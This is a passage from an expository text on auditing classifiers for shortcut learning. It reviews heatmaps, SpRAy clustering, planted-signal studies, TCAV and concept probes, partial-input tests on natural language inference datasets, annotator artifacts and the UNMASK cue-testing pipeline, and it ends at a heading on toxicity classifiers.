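Suppose a tiny network gives a picture a "horse" score of 10, with 8 coming from unit A and 2 from unit B. Unit A received 3 from the first pixel and 1 from the second, so the first pixel gets three quarters of A's relevance, or 6, and the second gets the other 2. Unit B received equal amounts from the second and third pixels, so each gets 1. The three pixels end up with 6, 3 and 1, which again add up to 10. Real networks also have negative contributions, which researchers handle with several variants of the rule. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser.

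Many other heatmaps use the *gradient*, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the current score. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two measures on a network that played the video game Breakout. Their own method highlighted the ball, while the gradient was strongest around the ball, in places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's score most.

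Bach and colleagues tested their heatmaps by scrambling regions of a picture, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order, so the heatmaps had located regions that mattered. But a heatmap shows only location. If it highlights a corner, the classifier might be using the tag, the grass behind it or the edge of the picture, and finding out which requires editing the picture.

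### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups. A person then inspects a few from each group. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a category and shrink it to a small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells.
2. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
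3. Write the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. Make a second matrix, D, with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal, and calculate the eigenvalues of D − W.
4. Count the eigenvalues at or near zero before the first large jump. This gives the number of groups, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to one.

For example, four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. If one more link joined the pairs, the second zero would rise to 0.59, and the groups would be less distinct.

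The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The same analysis found only one group in the photographs themselves and one in the network's heatmaps. The four groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures.

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at heatmaps, but SpRAy revealed a fault in the neural network, the classifier that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing this. When they filled the borders differently, the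 network's output changed substantially.

One tag produced two groups, which shows a weakness of the method. It compares where the relevance lies, and the tag's position in the grid changes with the picture's shape. A shortcut that appears in a new place each time, such as a texture, might not form a group at all. Someone also has to recognise what the pictures in a group have in common. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for browsing such groups and uses the horse classifier as an example.

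### Models with a planted fault

Successes like these show that explanations can reveal a shortcut, but not how often they miss one. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built such models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) for three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. In each task, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

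They then checked that the models had learned to rely on the signal. Their *spurious score* is the share of pictures that switch to the chosen class when the signal is added:

spurious score = P(output is class *j* with the signal | output was not class *j* without it)

If adding the tag switches 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays from another class to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class, and they excluded models in between. The experiment therefore tests whether explanations reveal almost total reliance on a signal, which should be easier to notice than the partial reliance that is probably more common in practice.

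They tested four kinds of gradient-based heatmap. They did not test relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse classifier, so the results do not apply directly to it. But the four they tested had done best in an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers.

They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture.

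| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty model's heatmap of a tagged picture, against an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| False alarm: sound model's heatmap of a tagged picture, against the same ideal heatmap | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| False alarm: sound and faulty models' heatmaps of tagged pictures, against each other | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
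| Unknown signal: sound and faulty models' heatmaps of untagged pictures, against each other | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Known signal, with blur instead of the tag | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Heatmaps highlighted the tag both for faulty models (first row) and for sound models that ignored it (second row), and for knees and dogs the difference was very small. With plain gradients on dogs, the sound models' heatmaps were closer to the ideal "tag only" picture than the faulty models' were (0.76 against 0.71). A tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and these methods may highlight such objects whether or not the model uses them. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to test whether the model relies on it.

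All four methods failed to find the blur, even though the signal was present across the whole background and the researchers knew exactly what to look for. The methods did best for the dogs, but even there the similarity of their heatmaps to the ideal one was at most 0.35.

The row for unknown signals is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps fail here, reasoning that if faulty and sound models produce similar heatmaps for ordinary pictures, nothing will alert an auditor to the fault. But the similarity was only 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. The better argument for their conclusion is that an auditor normally has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't show which model is faulty.

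### Concepts and influential training pictures

The researchers also tested two methods that do not produce heatmaps. The first, TCAV, measures whether a user-chosen concept affects a model's output. To test for a hospital tag, an auditor runs pictures with and without tags through the model, records the activations in one layer, and then trains a probe to separate the two sets of activations. The direction from the "no tag" side to the "tag" side is the *concept activation vector*. The auditor then takes pictures of one class and calculates, for each picture, whether shifting its activations slightly in that direction would raise the model's score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would. A score near 50% suggests that the concept is irrelevant.

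Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the hand X-ray models for reliance on the planted signals and on the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those directly, but struggled to detect the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But the scores for the parts of the hand did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models, so an auditor who looked only at those scores and had not thought to test for a tag would have had no reason to suspect one.

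The second method, *influence ranking*, looks for the training pictures that most affected a particular output. It estimates how the model's error on a test picture would change if a given training picture counted slightly more and the model were retrained. Retraining for every picture would take far too long, so the method approximates the result from gradients. For large networks, even the approximation takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate. The researchers therefore applied it to a simpler model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

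When a faulty model was given a tagged picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags too. This reveals the fault only if the auditor picks a tagged picture and notices what the results share. A popular quality check counts how many of the top-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, on the theory that a good model learns about a class from examples of that class. Faulty models scored higher on this check than sound ones because all the tagged training pictures came from one class.

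### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude from an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
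|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influence rankings also gave the sound models a 3. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models.

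Most of these 200 people were not professional auditors. Fifty-one were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Specialists with more time might do better. But a warning and a heatmap together were not enough for this group, and a doctor who has heard of shortcuts and receives a heatmap with each diagnosis is in roughly the same position.

### Evidence that people miss

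Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the explanations lacked the necessary information or people failed to see it. To find out, they replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to identify which kind of model had produced them. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

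In theory, the classifier's average error, in bits, could measure how far apart the two sets of explanations are. For a perfect classifier, this error equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers were not perfect, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

Accuracy also has a clear zero point, which the earlier measures lack. Cardozo and colleagues showed this with artificial heatmaps. On the earlier measure for known signals, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. On accuracy, perfect heatmaps scored 82% and noise scored 51%.

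They then tested real explanations on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. On flat shapes, the classifier identified faulty models with 72% to 83% accuracy from heatmaps and 80% to 89% from influential training pictures. On three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy from heatmaps was 99% to 100%. A method that extracts the concepts a model has detected did worse, at 57% to 74% across both collections, but still better than guessing.

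The explanations therefore contained evidence of the fault, but the strongest result is also the most puzzling. On three-dimensional shapes, a classifier given the heatmaps could tell faulty models from sound ones with at least 98% accuracy, even when the pictures lacked the signal and came from unrelated classes. Perfect heatmaps would not reveal the fault in such pictures, and the artificial perfect heatmaps scored only 49% on them. The classifier must have been using something other than the signal. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a model processes other classes too. Alternatively, the faulty and sound models may have differed in some other systematic way because of how they were trained.

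An auditor can't easily use this result. The classifier learned from 70 models known to have the same planted fault, whereas an auditor usually has one model and doesn't know what the fault might be. The signal was unknown only in that nobody gave the classifier a description of it.

### Concept probes that detect the background

TCAV did best when participants had a warning, but it depends on the probe having learned the right concept. In the X-ray studies, probes could detect a hospital in a model's activations even where the model might not use that information. A probe may also be accurate without detecting the concept it is named after, which matters too for probes meant to detect truth in language models.

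In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on the activations of a standard image network. They then trained a second set of probes that were deliberately wrong. For "horse", the positive examples were pictures without horses that the first probe had misclassified as horse pictures, so the second probe's training data contained no horses. On real examples of the objects, the deliberately wrong probes were still right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

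The two kinds of probe had also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out and placed them on random backgrounds. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to chance. Some of the drop may be because the new pictures looked unnatural, but other results also suggest that the probes relied on the surroundings. Only 16% of the positive evidence for an object came from inside its outline. Probes for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and probes for "building" often used the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

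Better training improved accuracy on random backgrounds a little. The best probes learned from outlines of the objects and had to treat every position in the picture alike. They scored 61% on random backgrounds but only 73% on ordinary pictures, so a developer who chose between probes by their accuracy on ordinary pictures would have rejected them.

The ordinary probes were still somewhat useful for TCAV. With the concept "dog", a step in the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. But a TCAV result can mislead if the example pictures share more than the concept. If all the tagged X-rays come from one hospital, the "tag" direction may partly represent that hospital's scanner. Using the same X-rays with and without the tag would avoid this, but someone has to think of the tag first.

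### Letting the method propose the concepts

Some methods try to remove that requirement by finding concepts automatically. ACE, one of the best known, cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments and uses each group as a concept for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation step would isolate their planted signals. It separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. If a signal never becomes a segment of its own, the later steps can't identify it as a concept.

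Newer systems use language models to describe what an explanation has highlighted. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents one for sound. It splits a recording into 0.1-second pieces and repeatedly silences some of them to see how the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model reduces the descriptions of 30 recordings to five concepts that recur in one class and not in the others. The system reports a concept only if at least three of the six audio models support it.

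To test it, the researchers paired five sounds with others that often accompany them in real recordings. In one version of the training data, for example, every recording of applause also contained laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the mean of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected.

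| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

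The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the system clearly named three of them. It reported the fourth only as "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to go back to the recordings to recognise it as wind. One of the six audio models had correctly identified the wind, but the voting rule, which is meant to remove sounds that a single model detects by mistake, discarded its answer.

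Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the system never named an accompanying sound that the classifier had not learned to use. They also tested classifiers trained on clean data, but those recordings contained no laughter or wind for the system to report. Only the dog and clock pair really tested for false alarms of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The system also reported "beep" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained on clean data. They traced the beep to music that the system had cut into short pieces, and the explosion to the noise of the applause itself. They did not count these as false alarms, but an auditor who didn't already know what the classifier had learned would have had to investigate both.

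### Known and unknown features

If an auditor already suspects a visible feature and can edit it, the most direct test is to add or remove it and count how often the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were faulty before they tried any explanation method. TCAV is useful when the feature is hard to edit but examples of it are easy to collect. A heatmap is weaker evidence than either, and it can show a tag only if the auditor chooses a picture that has one and generates the heatmap for the class linked to that tag.

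Whether an auditor finds an unknown feature depends largely on how common it is. The experiments with planted signals assumed that the auditor would see only pictures without the signal, but test pictures often come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same shortcuts. A fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone who looked at 20 random heatmaps of horses had a 99% chance of seeing at least one with a tag. If only one picture in 200 had been tagged, the chance would have been 10%. This helps explain why heatmaps exposed the horse classifier but did so badly in the controlled study. Methods such as SpRAy and the audio system improve the odds by examining many examples and grouping similar ones.

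Explanation methods identify possible shortcuts, which an auditor can then test by editing the images. Finding none is poor evidence that a classifier is sound, especially if the shortcut might be something like blur, which the heatmaps missed even when the researchers knew it was there.

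## Sentence-inference models that needed only half the input

For some tasks, an auditor can discover that a dataset contains shortcuts without knowing what they are. The auditor hides a part of the input that the task requires, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether it still beats guessing. This *partial-input test* became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, A and B, and decides whether A implies B, contradicts B, or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and neither implies nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

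The best-known collection of such pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000. Its makers used photo captions from Flickr as sentence A and paid crowd workers to write three versions of sentence B: one definitely true given A, one that might be true and one definitely not true. A later collection, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other texts.

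Labelling usually starts with the input, as when a radiologist receives an image and chooses a label, but these workers received a label and wrote the input. Most of the labels are therefore correct, but the sentences reflect the workers' habits. If a habit is associated with one label, a classifier can use it as a shortcut to predict that label. Researchers call the traces of these habits *annotation artifacts*.

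### Guessing the label from sentence B

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in sentence B alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The table compares their results with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

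| Dataset | Majority class | B alone, Gururangan and colleagues | B alone, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |

To find out how this was possible, Poliak and colleagues looked for words that gave the label away. For each word *w* and label *l*, they calculated the share of sentences containing the word that had the label:

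p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

| Label | Words in sentence B, with the share of their sentences that had this label |
|---|---|
| A implies B | "instrument" 90%, "least" 90%, "activity" 86% |
| A leaves B open | "tall" 93%, "birthday" 85%, "because" 83% |
| A contradicts B | "Nobody" 100%, "sleeping" 88%, "no" 84%, "cat" 84% |

The words suggest how workers wrote their sentences quickly. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a reason. Most captions describe an activity, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by saying that the person was asleep. Workers probably mentioned cats to contradict the captions of the many photographs of dogs.

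The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. The example about the two dogs comes from those instructions, and it replaces dogs with animals, moves them "outdoors" and adds a purpose. Length was also a clue to the label, since half of the sentences with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were labelled "leaves open". No single word was common enough to explain the result, so the classifier must have combined many cues.

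The network beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. In the other four, nobody had been asked to write sentence B. But success on sentence B alone does not always come from an artifact. In one dataset, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model that saw both sentences. Many of the B sentences there resembled "Experts were sentient", which is true regardless of sentence A, so some of the score came from knowledge of the world. In another, a program had created false statements by swapping words, and the network seems to have detected bad grammar.

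Replacing the workers with language models makes the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. They then trained BERT, another language model, to guess the label from B alone. It was right for 72% of the workers' sentences and for 86% to 96% of the models' sentences. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 sentences, usually to contradict a caption. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, against 92.7% for SNLI, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

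### What a model does with both sentences

The partial-input test measures how well sentence B alone predicts the labels in a dataset. If B predicts them well, a model can score well without comparing the two sentences, so a good score does not show that the model compares them. The test does not show that a model given both sentences relies on B alone, because the test uses a different model, which had only B to learn from.

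Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their B-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The difference in scores is consistent with that, but a model that used only the same cues as the B-only classifier would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs. The full model scored 72.7%, so it must often have used sentence A. The hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

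A more direct test keeps sentence B and changes sentence A. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote A by hand in 300 SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed. In one pair, they changed A from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so that B, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", went from contradicting A to being implied by it. They chose pairs that a simpler classifier had labelled correctly, usually from B alone, so the cues in B now pointed to the wrong label.

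RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was right on 91% of the unedited pairs. On the rewritten pairs, it was right on 76% to 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% for the sixth, from "leaves open" to "implies". Srikanth and Rudinger's title is therefore a little too strong. The model mostly followed sentence A, but the added details that mark a "leaves open" sentence may still have misled it.

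Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. In pairs that a model had labelled "implies" or "contradicts", they replaced A with a random A from another pair. The two sentences were then almost always unrelated, so a model that used A should have switched to "leaves open". Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which partial inputs were also highly predictive, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. The strength of a cue in the data therefore does not reliably predict how much a model relies on it.

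The results for MultiNLI may overstate reliance on B. The workers wrote each B in response to A, so the models had been trained on few pairs of unrelated sentences and may not have learned how to label them. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, one model's rate of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The test also fails to detect some shortcuts. A model that outputs "implies" whenever the sentences share many words would pass, because randomly paired sentences share few.

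Partial-input tests miss that shortcut too, since neither sentence alone contains it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain shortcuts. They planted one code word in sentence A and another in sentence B. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, but each pair identified one label. A model that saw both sentences could get every answer right from the code words, while a model that saw only one had to guess.

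The same tests work on much newer systems. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined language-model judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where the agent went wrong. In 311 logs from a text game, the benchmark's makers had caused the error themselves, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after it. A rule that chose the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what was written there, was right 99.7% of the time.

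Judges trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges not trained on the logs fell by at most 9. The trained judges rarely switched their answer to the new last step, so an auditor who counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed most of the drop.

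### The task or the labeller

Many workers used "nobody" and "sleeping", but a model can also learn the habits of individual workers. Dataset makers often hire a small group of good workers who each write hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether this matters. They used BERT and three datasets that recorded who wrote each example: MultiNLI, with 380 labellers, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (84 labellers) and CommonsenseQA (132).

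They first added the labeller's identity to each example as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain was not statistically significant. Who wrote a question should not affect its answer, so any real gain means that the labellers' habits predict the labels.

A model normally doesn't receive the labeller's identity, but it may be able to infer it from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive labellers in each dataset. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of a labeller's examples that the model identifies with the share of its guesses naming that labeller that are right. A perfect model scores 1. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MultiNLI. On OpenBookQA, the model scored 0.8 for a labeller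 who wrote 24% of the questions.

Labellers' individual habits can be faint in a single example but easier to detect across many. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four labellers who had labelled the same sentence pairs and explained their choices. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier identified the labeller from one label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When its input was averaged over 50 examples, it was right 96% of the time.

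In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues tested the models on labellers who were absent from the training data. For each dataset, they held out five different groups of five less productive labellers and compared accuracy on each group's examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy on five groups of new labellers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
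| OpenBookQA | −12.4, −13.7, −14.7, −19.4, −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The largest drop, 23 points, is imprecise because it came from only about 44 questions. But accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups, which is hard to explain by chance.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the new labellers had simply written harder questions. They held out one productive labeller at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing others to keep its size the same. If the examples were just hard, this should have made little difference, but accuracy rose quickly on both sets of questions, by 10 to 20 points. The model had needed examples of how the person wrote, or perhaps of the subjects they wrote about, since the experiment does not separate the two. On MultiNLI the change was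 small, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain most of the variation there.

These results are the reason to split data by labeller. A random split puts examples by the same people in both the training and test sets. On OpenBookQA, about a quarter of a random test set would come from one person, and the model would have trained on roughly a thousand other questions by that person. Any of that person's habits the model had learned would help it on the test but not on questions from other people. Splitting by labeller removes this advantage, much as testing a classifier at a new hospital removes the advantage it gets from recognising the old one. The test set should include several labellers, because one person's questions may be unusually easy or hard.

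Splitting the data by labeller doesn't remove habits that most labellers share, such as writing "never" or "nothing" to contradict a sentence. On MultiNLI, testing on new labellers made little consistent difference to accuracy, yet a model given only sentence B predicted the right label more than half the time. An auditor therefore needs to test both on new labellers and with sentence B alone.

### From a pattern in the data to reliance in the model

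Partial-input tests show that there are cues, and word lists suggest what they are, but someone still has to check which ones a model uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this whole process and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models they had trained on MultiNLI.

**Proposing cues.** The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 superficial patterns. It wrote a Python rule to check for each one. One rule looks for any of 21 negation words, such as "never", in sentence B. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the rules with their descriptions and sent faulty ones back for correction. The researchers then removed the rules that stayed faulty and merged duplicates, which left 172.

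**Testing the association.** For every rule and label, the program counted how often they occurred together. The published rates for the negation rule imply roughly these numbers for every 3,000 pairs:

| | A contradicts B | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in B | 316 | 278 |
| No negation word in B | 684 | 1,722 |

The odds of a contradiction are 316 to 278 with a negation word and 684 to 1,722 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.86. (Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but their tables show that it belongs to the whole list.)

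Fisher's exact test then calculates how likely such an uneven table would be if the rule and the label were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, that satisfies

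p<sub>k</sub> ≤ 0.05 × k / 516

It accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to about 5%. The program ran these tests on 70% of the pairs and repeated them on the other 30%, keeping only associations that passed in both parts and had an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then removed rules that were too common or predicted the label poorly, grouped those that tended to occur together, and kept the ten highest-scoring.

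**Screening the model.** The next step uses pairs where the cue and the correct label disagree, such as the 278 in the table that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If a model wrongly labels these "contradicts" more often than it does pairs without a negation word, it may be relying on negation, though pairs with negation may also be more confusing in other ways. The screen requires no new sentences, but here it ruled out none of the ten rules for either model.

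**Removing the cue.** Finally, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue with as few changes as possible while keeping the correct label. The Python rule checked that the cue was gone. Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without knowing the intended answer, and GPT-4o tried again if the labels didn't match. Each accepted rewrite forms a counterfactual pair with the original. The researchers then measured how much the model's probability for the associated label changed:

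Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A cue counted as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. For the negation rule, BERT's probability of "contradicts" fell by 7.9 points. Nine of the ten rules met this standard for BERT and six did for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the rules.

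| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT's average fall, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| B is over 1.5 times as long as A | Leaves open | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in B | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in A; "no" or "none" in B | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
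| "Always", "all" or "every" in A; "never", "none" or "no" in B | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The last rule is weak evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a rule, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it for this. BERT's probability fell about as much as it did for the negation rule, but there were only 27 pairs, too few to establish an effect of that size. The fourth rule is better evidence because it had 78 pairs and RoBERTa's probability hardly changed in the run they describe in detail, although the same edits had lowered BERT's.

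The first rule needs both sentences, so a partial-input test could not have found it. A separate test called HANS supports the result for BERT. It includes pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share all their words although neither implies the other. On such pairs, BERT was right 9.5% of the time on average. RoBERTa was right 80.5% of the time, so although the edits confirmed the cue for both models, they are little guide to how often it would cause errors.

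To check that the procedure could also return a negative result, the researchers ran it on BERT models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. In each of two collections, it found ten rules, mostly lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five rules in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples to test, and the tests confirmed none of them.

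This is reassuring, because such words are part of what the classifier is meant to detect. It does not show that the model ignores them. The edits had to keep the review negative, and a long review usually contains other signs that the writer hated the film, so removing "terrible" may change little. The test can miss reliance on a cue when the same input contains several others that point to the same answer.

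### Edits that change too much or too little

Some edits changed more than the cue. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted sentence-pair edits and found that 45 kept the correct label. The other five softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If A is "A man always walks to work", then "He never walks to work" contradicts it more sharply than "He rarely walks to work". A drop in a model's confidence that two sentences contradict each other may therefore be a correct response to the softer wording.

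This could matter a lot for effects of this size. Suppose one edit in ten turned a clear contradiction into a pair whose answer A leaves open. A perfect model's probability of "contradicts" would fall from 100% to 0% on those pairs and stay the same on the rest. The average fall would be 10 points, more than the 7.9 points for the negation rule. The actual distortion was probably smaller, since the reviewer's five cases were borderline. The comparison between models is also more reliable than either result alone, because BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits.

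Many edits also removed more than one cue, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a pair together. Part of the fall for one rule may therefore be due to another, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits for each cue. On a collection of online comments, they tried removing one cue at a time, and nine of ten rules still passed for BERT.

Edits can also change too little. In one pair, sentence B said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version said that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". This still contains a negation, but the rule counted it as gone because "cannot" was not among its 21 words. If BERT responds to negation in general, testing it with this edit would underestimate how much it relies on negation.

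Control edits would help to separate these effects. An auditor could reword the same amount of text but leave the cue in place, and see how much rewording alone changes the output. Xu and Gao did this with their judges by paraphrasing the faulty step in each log and, as a control, the step before it. Neither change made a significant difference, which suggests that these judges did not depend on the exact wording.

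The search for cues finds only patterns that someone can write as a short rule, such as a list of words or a comparison of lengths. Such rules cover much of what the SNLI and MultiNLI workers did, and the first stages also found patterns in RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. But a labeller's tone or choice of subjects is hard to write as a rule, so the search could miss habits that splitting the data by labeller would expose.

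## Toxicity classifiers and the beliefs of their labellers

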